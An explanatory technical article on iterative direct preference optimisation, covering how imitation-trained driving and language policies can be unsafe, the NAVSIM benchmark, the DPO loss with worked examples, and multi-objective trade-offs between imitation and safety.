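# Iterative direct preference optimisation on a policy's own samples, and the conflict between imitation and safety

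## Why can a policy that imitates people well still be unsafe?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a machine-learning model on comparisons. Each training example has one input and two outputs, one of them marked as better, and training makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one. In the iterative version, the model produces several outputs, a scoring procedure ranks them, the model trains on a good one and a bad one, and the cycle repeats. Developers first used DPO on language models and have since applied it to driving and robotics. It usually follows an earlier stage in which the model learns to copy people. Copying teaches a model a lot, but a model that copies people closely can still do dangerous things, which is much of the reason for adding the second stage.

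Researchers call the model being trained a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs given an input. A language model's input is a prompt, and its outputs are possible responses. For a self-driving car, the input is sensor data, the car's speed and a navigation command, and the outputs are trajectories, or paths for the next few seconds. The driving policy in *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigns a probability to each of 8,192 anchor trajectories, which are representative paths obtained by grouping recorded human trajectories. The most probable anchor becomes the plan.

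Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain that imitation is appealing because in many tasks, such as grasping an object with a robot arm, a person can easily show the right behaviour, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards it. However, the learner gets no feedback on how its own behaviour turns out.

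For language models the same procedure goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it often forms the first stage of training a model to behave as its developers want. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ the demonstrated response, and p the probability that the policy assigns to that response. The loss falls as the demonstrated responses become more probable. No other response appears in it.

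### Close to the demonstration, and dangerous

A driving policy can learn by a similar rule that uses distance instead of probability. The loss is lower when the planned trajectory is closer to the human one. Shang and colleagues describe two situations in which this rule goes wrong.

Overtaking is one case where close imitation can be unsafe. Suppose a human driver passes a van with 40 centimetres to spare. A path half a metre closer to the van hits it, yet its squared error at that point is only 0.25. A path that waits behind the van may end ten metres short of where the human ended, for a squared error of 100. The numbers are invented, but what matters is that the loss ranks the collision far ahead of the wait.

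In emergency braking, squared error ignores the direction of a mistake, which can determine whether the car crashes. Suppose the human stops three metres behind the car in front. A plan that stops four metres earlier than the human avoids a crash, but a plan that needs four metres more hits the car ahead. Both plans have a squared error of 16 because each differs from the human's stopping point by four metres.

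A policy that imitated its teacher without error would drive exactly as safely as the teacher, but every trained policy keeps some error, and a distance-based loss does not weight errors by the harm they cause. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how they drive. They also found that prediction error matches driving quality more closely when the validation data and error measure are better chosen, so it is a poor guide but still has some value.

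### NAVSIM and the PDM score

Measuring safety separately from likeness requires a test that looks at consequences. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, offered one for driving. Their benchmark, also called NAVSIM, consists of recorded real traffic scenes, about 103,000 for training and 12,000 for testing. In each scene the policy commits to a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along it in a simplified bird's-eye view and checks what happens. The result is the PDM score (PDMS), named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that rates its own options in this way:

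PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1.

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it is at fault in hitting a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP (ego progress, "ego" being the car under test) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of an estimate of what the rule-based planner could safely have covered.
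- TTC (time to collision) is 1 unless, at some moment, the car would come too close in time to a collision if it held its speed and heading. Then it is 0.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits.

A trajectory that hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps its distance, rides smoothly and covers 80 per cent of the reference distance scores 1 × 1 × (5·0.8 + 5·1 + 2·1) / 12 = 11/12, or about 0.92. If the same trajectory produces one near miss, TTC drops to 0 and the score to 6/12 = 0.5. If instead it cuts a corner and leaves the road, DAC is 0 and so is the whole score, however good the other parts are. Hitting a cyclist also reduces the whole score to 0. With a plain weighted sum, good progress could partly offset a collision. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*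 (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for multiplying the parts of its own training reward, which it does by adding logarithms.

The formula applies to one scene at a time, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to the averaged columns of a results table. TransFuser, a planner trained on human trajectories, averages 97.7 on NC, 92.8 on DAC, 79.2 on EP, 92.8 on TTC and 100 on comfort. Applying the formula to those averages gives 80.1, but the average of its per-scene scores is 84.0.

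The imitation planners that Dauner and colleagues tested scored about 84, against 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. They scored almost perfectly on comfort, so copying people teaches a policy to drive smoothly, but it is less effective at teaching it to stay on the road. A policy that Shang and colleagues trained only on human trajectories scored 82.5 overall and 91.2 on DAC, so it left the road in nearly 9 per cent of test scenes.

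That figure is worse than it looks, because of how the benchmark chose its scenes. NAVSIM keeps only scenes in which the human's own trajectory scores at least 0.8, and by the formula no trajectory that leaves the road or causes a collision can reach 0.8. So every demonstration in the training set stayed on the road, and the policy still did not learn to. (The same filter guarantees the human drivers their perfect marks for collisions and road-keeping, which makes the comparison with people somewhat flattering to people.)

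Planners have improved a good deal since then. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a PDMS of 94.6 for a planner trained on 134,000 extra samples, which is practically level with the human drivers. But PDMS leaves out some aspects of driving, such as obeying traffic lights. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes a second version of the benchmark that adds checks on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and another comfort measure.

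NAVSIM is also non-reactive, meaning that other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the policy brakes much harder than the human did, the car behind does not slow down for it. NAVSIM does not count a collision from behind as the policy's fault, so a plan that stops short may lose points for progress or comfort but not for the collision, even where a real driver behind might have had no time to react. This weakens the braking example a little, since stopping early is usually the safer error but NAVSIM sometimes treats it as safer than it is. Even so, when Dauner and colleagues ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in a longer simulation that calls the planner repeatedly, PDMS predicted the results better than a distance-based score did.

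### Errors that compound

NAVSIM runs the policy once per scene, and a single four-second plan cannot reveal how an imitating policy's errors build up over successive decisions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that behaviour cloning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, while a policy in use changes its own future inputs. On a road, a small steering error puts the car slightly off the line that the human drove. The demonstrations contain few examples from there, so the next error is more likely and larger.

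Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much worse than the expert an imitating policy can do. Let ε be the policy's probability of a mistake per step in the situations that the expert meets, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the policy's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the policy can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and after each mistake it may do badly for all the steps that remain. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, independent mistakes would add up to 0.1 on average, while the worst-case bound is 10.

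In one experiment, a simple controller learned to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a person, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, a controller trained to copy a near-optimal planner kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never included standing right in front of one.

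Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (for dataset aggregation). It lets the learner drive, records the situations it gets into and asks the expert what to do in each. It then adds the answers to the training data and trains the learner again. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. Each round used the same amount of data as before, but the data now came from the places where the learner went.

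Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is in general. Foster and colleagues showed that with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, the performance gap between a deterministic expert and its copy grows only in proportion to T, rather than quadratically, if the model can represent the expert and uses the same parameters at every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow as tasks got longer.

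Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such guarantees rely on matching the expert's choices exactly, which is feasible for words or button presses but not for a steering angle. For continuous actions, they prove that a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth, deterministic expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. In their simulation of such a system, applying no control at all worked better than every learned policy. They also found that the problem is less severe when the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of situations, or when the policy commits to several actions at a time. A driving policy that picks whole trajectories partly meets the second condition. These results are worst cases on constructed systems, so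 they establish that low training error cannot guarantee safe driving, but not how often real cars drift in this way.

### Good answers without bad ones

Language models choose from a fixed set of tokens (words or pieces of words), so on this theory their errors compound more mildly. Another gap in SFT is that its loss raises the probability of the demonstrated answer but has no term for bad answers. Because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other answers must fall, but nothing in the loss specifically lowers the probability of harmful ones.

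*ORPO* (2024) tested this on OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, using a dataset that gives a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. It fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses only and tracked the probability of both. Both probabilities rose, and at times the rejected responses were more probable than the preferred ones. This is probably because the two responses to a prompt share a topic, format and tone, which the model was learning from the preferred one. One small model is weak evidence about larger ones, but the loss has no term that penalises rejected responses, whatever the model's size.

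SFT can still improve safety, since demonstrations can include polite refusals of dangerous requests, but the results depend heavily on the data and the model. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares safety datasets for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. One dataset, STAR-1, improved safety consistently across categories of harm, while two others brought marginal or negative changes. STAR-1 helped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model notably but did almost nothing for IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview. Imitation can also make a model less safe. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which fine-tuning on a small number of carefully chosen harmful examples badly weakened a model's safeguards.

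### What a preference pair adds

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. It provides the information that demonstrations leave out. In the braking example, the plan that stops early and the plan that hits the car ahead have the same squared error, but a preference pair can mark the first as chosen and the second as rejected.

Samples from the policy that are used in preference pairs are called candidates, and whatever ranks them is called the scorer. The scorer may be a person, a rule-based simulator such as NAVSIM, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict people's preferences. The pairs miss any fault that the scorer doesn't check for. For example, PDMS doesn't check whether a trajectory runs a red light, so if PDMS ranks the candidates, no pair will mark a trajectory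 as rejected for that reason.

Preference training needs a fixed reference, because a policy optimised for a score without constraint may lose what it learned from people. DPO uses a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model, often taken just after the imitation stage. The DPO loss depends on how far the probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs have moved from their values under the reference policy.

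The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a whole distribution has moved. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new and old probabilities, and averages it over outputs drawn from the new distribution. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If the reference policy gives two trajectories 50 per cent each and the trained policy gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.51, because the divergence depends on their order.

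Preference pairs can come from anywhere, including other models or old logs. On-policy data are samples from the policy in training, or from a very recent version of it. They are preferable because, as in the kart example, data from elsewhere may correct mistakes that this policy would never make and miss the ones it makes all the time. DAgger needed an expert who could name the right action in every situation the learner got into. A scorer only has to judge which of two attempts was better, which is easier.

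## How does iterative DPO learn from a policy's own samples?

Training has to turn a scorer's preference between two candidates into a change in the policy's probabilities. Before DPO, developers usually did this by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a reward model on people's comparisons and then adjusted the policy to increase its reward, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples from the policy throughout training, which takes a lot of compute, and it can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can pursue the same goal with a much simpler loss, computed on a fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO uses this loss but restores some of the sampling from the policy.

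### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the goal that RLHF already had. Let π be the policy in training, π₀ the reference policy, and r(x, y) the reward of output y for input x. The best policy is the one that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over outputs drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging this price. A reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, and a policy trained on reward alone may end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

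Exactly one policy maximises this expression:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. It holds because, for a given input, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from the policy the formula gives. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π is that policy.

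A smaller β lets the same reward move the policy further from the reference policy. In an invented example, the reference policy gives output A a probability of 0.20. A has a reward of 0.1 and all other outputs have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the factor for A is e^0.1, or about 1.11, and its probability rises only to 0.22 after normalisation. With β = 0.1, the factor is e, or about 2.72, and the probability rises to 0.40.

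Nobody can use the formula directly on a language model, because Z(x) would be a sum over every possible response. (A driving policy with 8,192 anchor trajectories is an exception, since a simulator could score them all.) Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

On this reading, every policy is the best policy for some reward, which we can identify from the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference probabilities. Researchers call β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] the implicit reward.

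DPO also uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that someone prefers output y⁺ to output y⁻ as σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is one point higher wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is three points higher wins 95 per cent. Z(x), which nobody can compute, cancels out because it is the same for both outputs and the probability depends only on the difference between their rewards.

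Let y⁺ be the chosen output of a pair and y⁻ the rejected one. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded preference:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Training averages this over all pairs. Each pair requires four probabilities, two from each policy, and no separate reward model.

### One pair, worked through

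Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen output a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.30. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that an update moves the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.24, and that β = 0.1. Then:

- the chosen output contributes log(0.25/0.20) = 0.223
- the rejected output contributes log(0.24/0.30) = −0.223
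- the difference, multiplied by β, is 0.0446
- σ(0.0446) = 0.511
- the loss is −log 0.511 = 0.671

The policy used to favour the wrong output and now slightly favours the right one, yet the loss has hardly changed. The loss depends on how far the ratio of their probabilities has shifted from its reference value, not on which output is more probable. Here the ratio has risen from 0.67 to 1.04, but β scales that shift down. With β = 1, the same probabilities would give a loss of 0.495.

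To bring the loss down to 0.1 with β = 0.1, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of about six billion. Small changes in token probabilities can produce this growth because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both responses are 300 tokens long, a change of less than 4 per cent in the probability of each token is enough.

The gradient shows in which direction each pair pushes the policy, and how hard:

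∇L = −β · w · (∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x))

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight w is the probability, according to the implicit reward, that the rejected output is better than the chosen one. It starts at 0.5 and has fallen only to 0.489 in the example, so the next step will be almost as strong. Once the chosen output's implicit reward is far above the rejected output's, w is close to zero and the pair has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving w out can cause a language model to degenerate.

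β therefore works in two ways. It multiplies the gradient, so a small β makes each push gentler, but it also delays the point at which w shrinks, so the pushes go on for longer and the policy can end up further from the reference. The loss is blind to one thing that matters later: it would also be 0.671 if the two probabilities had fallen to 0.156 and 0.150, so a lower loss does not guarantee a more probable chosen output.

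### The loop

In the original recipe, the reference policy writes the pairs and people label them. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, in which other models wrote the responses. Either way, the pairs stay the same while the policy changes, so they become less and less on-policy as training goes on. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could learn from unlabelled prompts by labelling its own responses. Iterative DPO does something close to that, usually with a separate scorer:

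1. Take the policy that imitation learning produced, and keep a frozen copy as the reference policy.
2. For each input in a batch, draw K candidates from the current policy.
3. Score every candidate.
4. Mark the best candidate as chosen and the worst as rejected, and discard the rest. If all K candidates score the same, the input yields no pair.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
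6. Return to step 2 with the updated policy and, usually, new inputs.

This is close to DAgger, with a scorer in place of the expert.

### Origin, and what "iterative" covers

Xu, Lee and colleagues proposed a method they called Iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (December 2023). The paper was mainly about a different preference loss, the Pairwise Cringe Loss, and they wanted to know whether the repeated rounds of training that helped it would also help DPO. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The trained model generated four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a new pair. They then started again from the SFT model and trained it on the old and new pairs together.

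In the same month, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Xiong, Dong and colleagues, derived a similar procedure from theory. It treats preference training as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner makes one choice per input and then sees how good it was, and adds the KL penalty to the learner's objective. It develops algorithms for fixed data, fresh samples and a mixture of the two. On theoretical grounds, it recommends pessimism for fixed data, which means discounting outputs that the data barely cover, and optimism for fresh samples, which means trying outputs whose value is still uncertain. The plain loop above has no such rule for exploring and samples outputs that are already probable under the policy. In the experiments, practical versions of the paper's algorithms did better than DPO.

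Later papers use "iterative" for rather different amounts of resampling, and it helps to keep four procedures apart:

- **Offline DPO** trains on a fixed set of pairs, often from other models. In the dialogue experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, an unidentified language model wrote the responses.
- **One round on the policy's own samples** draws candidates once, before training. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, do this in half of their main experiments and still class the training as offline.
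- **Several rounds** repeat the sampling with the updated policy. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, run three rounds, each on a third of the prompts.
- **Fully online training** draws new samples at every training step, as PPO does.

By this count, the original Iterative DPO was an offline stage followed by a single round on the model's own samples. If iterative DPO beats offline DPO, the improvement may therefore come from fresh samples, repetition, extra prompts or a scorer that offline DPO did not have.

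Researchers adopted iterative DPO quickly. By 2024, a version of Llama-3-8B trained with it was publicly available. In 2025, Shang and colleagues applied preference training to driving with DriveDPO. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still used iterative DPO as the strong method that a less resource-intensive method should match. All the language models trained in the experiments described here have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

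### How many candidates, how often, and measured against what

A fault can become a rejected output only if it appears among the K candidates, so a small K can leave rare faults uncorrected for many rounds. If a policy produces a dangerous output 5 per cent of the time for a certain input, the probability that at least one candidate is dangerous is 19 per cent with four candidates, 34 per cent with eight, and 56 per cent with sixteen.

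Xu and colleagues used four candidates, Zhang and colleagues eight, and Rashidinejad and Tian five or ten. Generating and scoring more candidates takes more compute and makes the top-ranked candidate more likely to be one that the scorer overrates.

Frequent resampling keeps the pairs close to what the policy currently does, but training has to stop each time while the policy generates new responses and the scorer rates them. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, against 0.92 hours for offline DPO. With a fixed set of prompts, more rounds also mean less training in each. Splitting their 4,700 prompts across three rounds, in batches of 64, allows about 24 updates per round.

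Implementations of iterative DPO differ in where each round begins. Xu and colleagues restarted each round from the SFT model and kept the old pairs in the training data, much as DAgger adds new corrections to the old ones. Zhang and colleagues describe each round as continuing from the latest policy and training only on new pairs. Restarting prevents one round's errors from carrying over directly in the policy's weights, but they can still carry over through the pairs.

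The reference policy can stay fixed or move with the policy, and the closed-form solution shows that this choice makes a large difference. If the reference policy stays fixed and every round trains all the way to the best policy for β = 0.1, every round has the same solution. Output A from the earlier example, with its reward of 0.1, has a probability of 0.40 after one round and still 0.40 after three. Extra rounds help only to the extent that new samples improve the estimate of the reward.

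If each round uses the latest policy as its reference instead, the factor exp(r/β) applies again each round, and the probability of A rises from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.65 and then 0.83. Three rounds with a moving reference have the same solution as one round with β divided by three. A policy that learned from human demonstrations can therefore move further from them with each round, even though β stays the same.

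Real training does not reach these solutions. The Bradley–Terry model was made for judges who sometimes disagree, but a deterministic simulator always gives the same trajectory the same score. When a scorer always prefers the same output of a pair, no solution exists, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs widens. The learning rate and the number of updates therefore also help to keep the policy near its reference.

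### What repetition buys

Four experiments show how general quality changes from round to round, where each round trains on the policy's own samples. Each reports win rates, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a comparison response. The judge and the comparison differ between experiments, so only figures in the same row of the table can be compared. Two rows use AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 is the judge, with a correction for GPT-4's tendency to prefer longer answers. One of these rows comes from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024).

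| Experiment | Start | Offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-7B | 36.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues, Gemma-2B | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 | – |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.4 | – | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | – | 63.3 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |

Moving from imitation to any kind of preference training brings a large gain. In the benchmark that Xu and colleagues used, raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 52,000 improved the SFT model's score from 36.7 to 39.2, while DPO on 10,000 preference pairs reached 50.2. A further round on the model's own samples added 3.4 points, but it also introduced 20,000 new prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from self-sampling.

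In two of the experiments, each round added less than the one before. Rashidinejad and Tian's DPO baseline gained 6.6 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Lin and colleagues' second round added 0.3.

Rashidinejad and Tian split the prompts between their three rounds, so the first round used only some of them. When they trained the same starting model in a single round on all the prompts, it reached 44.2, more than after three rounds. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with GPT-4 as judge, the two procedures were about level, at 38.4 for the single round and 38.8 for three. The tuning may have differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the rise from 33.4 to 42.4 came from training on more prompts, and that repeating the loop may have contributed little.

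Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these causes. Offline and iterative DPO started from the same SFT model and used the same 4,700 prompts in total. The scorer was trained on the same preference pairs as offline DPO, so iterative DPO had no additional human judgements. After one round, with a third of the prompts used, iterative DPO was far behind offline DPO. It had nearly caught up after two rounds and was 9.4 points ahead after three.

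This is the best evidence of the four that some part of the loop helps, although it covers only one small model and one dataset. A larger reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged the responses, so the result measures how well each method recovers that model's preferences. People might have judged the responses differently.

### Why a separate scorer helps

A scorer trained on the same pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, so it is not obvious why the policy can learn anything from the scorer's ratings of new samples. The usual explanation is that on-policy data let a policy correct its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues accept this as part of the answer but argue that the kind of scorer matters too.

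A policy trained with DPO can score responses itself, without an additional model, because the ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's is an implicit reward. The alternative is an explicit preference model, a separate network that gives each response a single score. Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO with each. After three rounds, the win rate was 72.7% with the explicit model and 66.8% with the implicit reward, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. On these numbers, the explicit model accounts for a little under two thirds of the advantage over offline DPO, and fresh samples still bring some gain without it.

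Lin and colleagues had found a similar pattern two years earlier. They trained an explicit reward model and an implicit one on the same preference dataset and tested how often each picked the response labelled as preferred. The two were about equally accurate on new examples from that dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 per cent of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

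Those gaps are modest, but they occur where the loop depends most on the scorer. Each round changes the policy, so the scorer must judge responses that look less and less like its training data. When Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, two rounds raised the win rate from 10.1 to 13.9 with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1 with the implicit reward.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scorers, which share the same data and underlying network, to the last layer. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the explicit scorer's last layer uses about 2,000 parameters to turn the network's representation of a response into one number. The implicit reward uses the layer that assigns probabilities to tokens, which has about 103 million parameters, and adds up a separate term for every token of the response. It therefore has many more ways to fit a preference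 label without learning anything general.

They tested the idea by choosing the winner of every training pair with a coin toss. The explicit scorer could not fit these random labels and stayed at chance. DPO fitted them almost perfectly, and its predictions on real preferences became worse than chance. The implicit reward therefore memorises more readily, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that memorising causes the whole difference in the loop.

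If the explicit model's judgement is valuable, some of the benefit should be available without resampling. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a policy offline on the original pairs, but replaced each hard label with the explicit model's estimate of how likely the preference was. A preference given a probability of 60 per cent then has less influence on training than one given 95 per cent. This reached 67.9 in 1.55 hours. They describe the result as comparable to iterative DPO, which is generous given that it was nearly five points lower in this experiment, but it recovered half of the advantage for a little over half the training time. Using the same soft labels in iterative DPO gave the highest result, 74.3.

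The loop is also fragile because it depends on its scorer. Zhang and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random before training the explicit model. With 30 per cent flipped, iterative DPO still finished ahead of offline DPO, by 54.4 to 49.1. With 45 per cent flipped, its win rate fell with every round, from 19.3 to 12.8 and then 11.3, while offline DPO reached 37.6. Few real datasets are likely to be that noisy, so the downward trend matters more than the exact numbers. When the scorer is bad enough, each additional round trains the policy further towards the scorer's mistakes.

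A prompted language model can be a poor scorer in this way. In another test, Zhang and colleagues treated a larger model's judgements as the right answers. A 2-billion-parameter model that was only prompted to choose the better response agreed with them 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Training the same model for the task raised agreement to 68 per cent, and the explicit preference model reached 82 per cent.

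A rule-based driving simulator avoids some of these problems because it has no training data to memorise and applies the same formula to every trajectory. NAVSIM has a different weakness under repeated training. It is non-reactive, so its scores become less realistic the further the policy's candidates move from what the human driver did.

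## Why do imitation and safety together pose a multi-objective problem?

A driving policy that trains on NAVSIM's scores should stay fairly close to human driving, where those scores are most realistic. It also has to leave the human's path where following it imperfectly would be dangerous. Training therefore has two objectives, similarity to human driving and safety, and both depend on the same parameters. Some parameter changes improve both, but when a change improves one and worsens the other, whoever trains the policy has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

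### Pareto optimality and conflicting gradients

Suppose imitation and safety each have their own loss. One policy dominates another if it is no worse on either loss and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no attainable policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss values that such policies reach. Sener and Koltun (2018) explain in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* why training needs these definitions. If one policy imitates better and another is safer, nobody can rank them without deciding how much each objective matters.

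The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting if their inner product is negative, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. When two gradients conflict, a small step that lowers one loss as fast as possible raises the other.

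An invented planner with two parameters shows what this does and doesn't imply. The planner is passing a parked van. Let x be the extra room it leaves compared with the human driver, in units of ten centimetres, and let y be a sideways wobble that makes the driving both less human and less safe. The losses are

imitation loss = (x² + y²) / 2

safety loss = ((x − 5)² + y²) / 2

The imitation loss is lowest at x = 0 and the safety loss at x = 5, which is half a metre more than the human left. At x = 1 and y = 1, the gradients are (1, 1) for imitation and (−4, 1) for safety. Their inner product is 1·(−4) + 1·1 = −3, so they conflict. Yet this planner is not Pareto-optimal, because removing the wobble by reducing y to 0 would improve both losses. A trade-off is unavoidable only when y = 0 and x lies between 0 and 5. Conflicting gradients are therefore weak evidence of a real trade-off, since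 there may be a change that improves both objectives that training has not yet made.

### Weighted sums

The usual way to train on several objectives is scalarisation, which combines them into one number, most often a weighted sum. Here the sum is w times the imitation loss plus (1 − w) times the safety loss. In the example, the best planner for a given w has no wobble and x = 5(1 − w). This planner leaves 25 centimetres more room than the human when w = 0.5, but only 5 centimetres more when w = 0.9. The compromise also depends on the scale of the losses. If the safety loss were ten times as large, w = 0.5 would give about 45 centimetres, so equal weights do not mean equal importance.

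Minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal result, as Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) note in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* When the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, as in the example), every point on the front minimises the sum for some choice of weights. A developer can then try many weights and pick the result they prefer.

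This fails when the attainable set is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two attainable results can pass through results that no policy attains. Suppose only three policies are possible:

| Policy | Imitation loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

All three are Pareto-optimal. The weighted sum is 6 for B whatever the weights, 10(1 − w) for A and 10w for C. Either A's or C's sum is always 5 or less, so B never has the highest sum, even though a developer might well prefer it to either extreme.

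Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that this can happen even in linear networks where several tasks share a layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit each task as well as a separate model would, so there is no trade-off. With fewer units, the tasks compete for capacity, and the attainable results form several curved surfaces. No weighted sum can reach a point in the valley where surfaces meet. In their three-task example, the balanced point is unreachable.

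Hu and colleagues suggest randomisation as a remedy. Choosing between A and C with a fair coin gives an average of 5 on both losses, which is lower than B's on each. This is little help in driving, though, because half of all journeys would use the policy with the worst safety loss.

### Changing the update instead of the weights

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun adapted to large neural networks, recalculates the weights at every step. For two gradients g₁ and g₂, it finds the α between 0 and 1 that makes

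α·g₁ + (1 − α)·g₂

as short as possible, and moves the parameters against the result. If the shortest combination is not zero, a small enough step improves both losses. For the planner at x = 1 and y = 1, α is 0.8 and the combination is (0, 1), so the step reduces the wobble and leaves x alone. The plain sum of the gradients is (−3, 2). A small step against that sum would lower the safety loss but make imitation slightly worse, because the safety gradient is larger and dominates.

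Sener and Koltun tested MGDA on images of two overlaid digits, where one network had to recognise both. Equal weights gave 96.5 per cent accuracy on the left digit and 95.0 on the right. MGDA reached 97.3 and 95.9, about the same as two separate networks. They also searched over fixed weights and found none that did as well.

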